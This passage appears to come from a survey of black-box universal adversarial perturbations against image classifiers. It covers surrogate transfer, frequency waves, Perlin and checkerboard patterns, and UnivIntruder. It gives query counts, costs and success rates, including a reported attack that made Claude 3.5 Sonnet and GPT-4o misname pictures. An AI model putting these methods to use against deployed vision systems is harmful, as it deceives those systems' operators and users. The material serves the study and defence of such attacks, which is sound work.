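PSP-UAP needs no photographs, but its surrogates and targets all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same ImageNet pictures. An attacker may have no surrogate trained on the same data as an unfamiliar service. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 attack methods and finds that the surrogate and target share training data in nearly all the tests.

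To measure the effect, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar sources, and trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes of them. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations, to fool these surrogates. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that shared the targets' training data and classes. The table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points, which is not the same as a fooling rate.

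| Surrogates | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | Shared data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | Not reported | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Not reported | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing data and classes added 4 to 14 points compared with the 25-class surrogates. The usual tests, which give the attacker these advantages, therefore overstate the threat, but the attack remains strong without them. A single two-class surrogate was much weaker, with an average drop of 20.5 points.

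The test still somewhat favors the attacker. It used only six classes to train the generators and evaluate the perturbations, and the new pictures came from web searches for ImageNet's class names. ImageNet's own pictures also came from search engines, so the two sets are probably very similar. A surrogate trained on holiday photographs would probably work less well against a classifier of medical scans.

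Label queries can bring a surrogate closer to its target, using the same binary search as the per-image methods. Jalwana and colleagues gradually changed a picture of one class into a picture of another, used the target's labels to find where the label switched, and trained the surrogate on pictures from either side of that point. With 10,000 such pictures per class, the attack improved by 5.1%. Simple blends of two photographs improved it by about 3.5%, with ten times as many pictures. Boundary points for single images can contribute to a universal perturbation, but only as training data, and the gain is small for so many labels.

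### Waves with two settings

Without a surrogate, an attacker can still guess what kind of pattern will disturb a network. Convolutional networks respond strongly to regular waves, for a reason that one row of pixels can illustrate. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose the filter doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours:

- The row +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes +4, −4, +4, −4, the same wave but four times as strong.
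- The slower wave +1, 0, −1, 0 becomes +2, 0, −2, 0, twice as strong.
- A row of equal values becomes all zeros.

A convolutional layer turns any regular wave into a wave of the same frequency, so among perturbations of a fixed l2 norm, a single wave can produce the strongest response. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) prove this for a stack of convolutional layers, if the layers are linear and the picture wraps around at its edges. Layers that shrink the picture mix a few waves together. Real networks are not linear, so the proof is a reason to try waves but does not guarantee that they work.

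The attack adds the same wave to every image. Two whole numbers set the wave's frequency, one for each direction. The attacker tries different frequencies on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most labels. Intermediate frequencies were the most effective. On ImageNet, a single wave changed the labels of around 40% of images at an l-infinity limit of 10 and around 70% at 20, across several convolutional networks.

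The wave compares surprisingly well with DUAttack, which would take a million queries to do about as well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on GoogLeNet, though DUAttack did much better on VGG16. The wave's l2 norm is also well below that of DUAttack's perturbations, at about 2,740 if the wave peaks at 10.

The number of queries depends on how many frequencies the attacker tries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, so testing each on 100 images would take about 102,000 queries. The same test on ImageNet would take about 5 million, but trying only every eighth frequency in each direction leaves 784 frequencies and about 78,000 queries. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number further. Because one wave works on several networks, an attacker could also choose it on a surrogate without querying the target.

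### Procedural noise

Procedural noise is a formula that film and game artists use to draw natural-looking textures such as clouds or wood grain. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) tests whether these textures, which look like universal perturbations, also act like them.

Their main example is Perlin noise. The formula lays a grid over the picture, assigns a random direction to each grid corner, and computes a smooth value p at every pixel from the four nearest corners. It then adds up to four copies of this pattern, each twice as fine as the last:

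S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ₂), for n from 1 to Ω.

Taking sin(2πφS) turns the smooth clouds into sharp bands, like the contour lines on a map. The result depends on the grid spacings λ₁ and λ₂, the number of copies Ω, and the density of the bands φ, so a searcher has four numbers to choose instead of 150,528.

Co and colleagues tested the patterns on 5,000 ImageNet images and five convolutional networks, one of them adversarially trained. Patterns with random settings fooled the networks on more than half of the images on average, far more than random noise of the same l-infinity norm. The best single patterns fooled a network on up to 90% of the images. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) extends the attack to two other textures, Simplex and Worley noise.

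Co and colleagues choose the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which needed about a fifth as many queries as random choice. Their best-known figure, an average of fewer than 10 queries per successful attack, is for attacks that choose settings separately for each image, not for finding a universal pattern.

The search can still take very few queries. Generating a pattern with random settings takes none, and such a pattern already fools more than half of the images on average. Choosing a better one also takes few queries, because changing the settings redraws the whole pattern and can change the fooling rate by tens of percentage points. If one pattern fools 60% of all images and another fools 40%, and the searcher tests them on separate samples of 50 images, the better one scores higher about 97% of the time. Separate samples are much less reliable when the patterns differ by only one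 percentage point, as in the earlier example.

Testing 50 patterns on 50 images would take 2,550 queries, including those for the original labels. Measuring the best pattern's fooling rate on 1,000 new images would take another 2,000. At Google's prices, the whole search would cost about $5. This is a calculation, not a reported experiment, but together with the measured fooling rates it is the strongest evidence that universal searches don't have to take millions of queries. They take that many when they adjust every pixel value separately, which a good guess about the pattern makes unnecessary.

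A guessed pattern can also replace the search entirely. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) added a checkerboard to every ImageNet picture, without using queries, training images or a surrogate. Average accuracy over eight networks fell to 25.3%, compared with 32.3% for vertical stripes, 35.9% for horizontal stripes and 67.3% for random noise. The best earlier attack in their comparison, which trains a surrogate on a few pictures and fits a separate perturbation to each image, lowered accuracy to 31.2%.

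However, these patterns could change pixel values by up to 25.5 steps out of 255, more than twice the usual limit for universal perturbations. Accuracy under the patterns also varied widely, from 2.3% on MobileNet v2 to 50.5% on SENet. All these networks, like the ImageNet networks in the tests of waves and Perlin noise, were convolutional, so the results don't show how well simple patterns work on transformers.

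### Starting a per-image search from a universal pattern

A universal perturbation can also shorten a search on a single image. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* with UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP as its surrogate. The attacker needs the target's class names and a set of public images, but not the target's training data.

UnivIntruder measures how adding the perturbation changes CLIP's code for a picture, and compares this change with the difference between CLIP's codes for the names of the picture's own class and the class the attacker wants. Repeated updates bring the change closer to the wanted class and further from all others. Random rotations, shifts and patches keep the perturbation from depending on fine details. Without them, UnivIntruder's success rate on ImageNet fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%, depending on the type of network.

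The researchers used the finished pattern as the starting point for Sign Flip Attack, a label-only search that randomly flips the signs of a few entries of a perturbation. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images and an l-infinity limit of 16, this cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images took 12 queries or fewer. The attack was apparently targeted, which would explain why both averages are far above the few hundred queries that ADBA and DPAttack need to produce any wrong label.

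If half the images took at most 12 queries, the other half must have averaged about 4,700. The universal pattern therefore nearly completes the search on some images but leaves a long search on the rest. Computing the pattern takes no queries to the target, so the saving of about 8,200 queries per image begins with the first image. Although the pattern shortens the search, the perturbations that the search returns are still specific to their images, so they don't directly provide a universal pattern.

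Transfer results suggest that a per-image perturbation from the same surrogate is not a better starting point than UnivIntruder's single pattern. At a limit of 16, two per-image attacks that used CLIP as their surrogate produced the chosen label on 4.0% and 5.5% of ImageNet pictures, averaged over seven families of networks. UnivIntruder's pattern did so on 30.4%. However, Xu and colleagues did not use the per-image perturbations to start a search, and UnivIntruder's advantage may come from its other features rather than from universality.

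They also tried the pattern on commercial systems, using 100 pictures and the target "hen". Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a hen, alone or with the real object, for 80% of the pictures, and GPT-4o did so for 54%. Both models are now long out of date. Four rival attacks, computed on networks trained on ImageNet, had average success rates of only 7% to 13% across seven commercial systems. This supports the criticism that success between ImageNet networks does little to predict success on other targets.

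UnivIntruder's own transfer fails in several cases:

- **Small limits on transformers:** at a limit of 16, the pattern produced the label "hen" on 49.4% of pictures for MobileNet, but on 14.1% for vision transformers and 12.7% for Swin Transformers.
- **Difficult target classes:** at a limit of 32, the average success rate was 69.7% for "hen" and 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on colours or coarse features that a small perturbation can't imitate.
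- **Adversarially trained networks:** on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 32, the success rate fell from about 97% on ordinary networks to between 15% and 30%.
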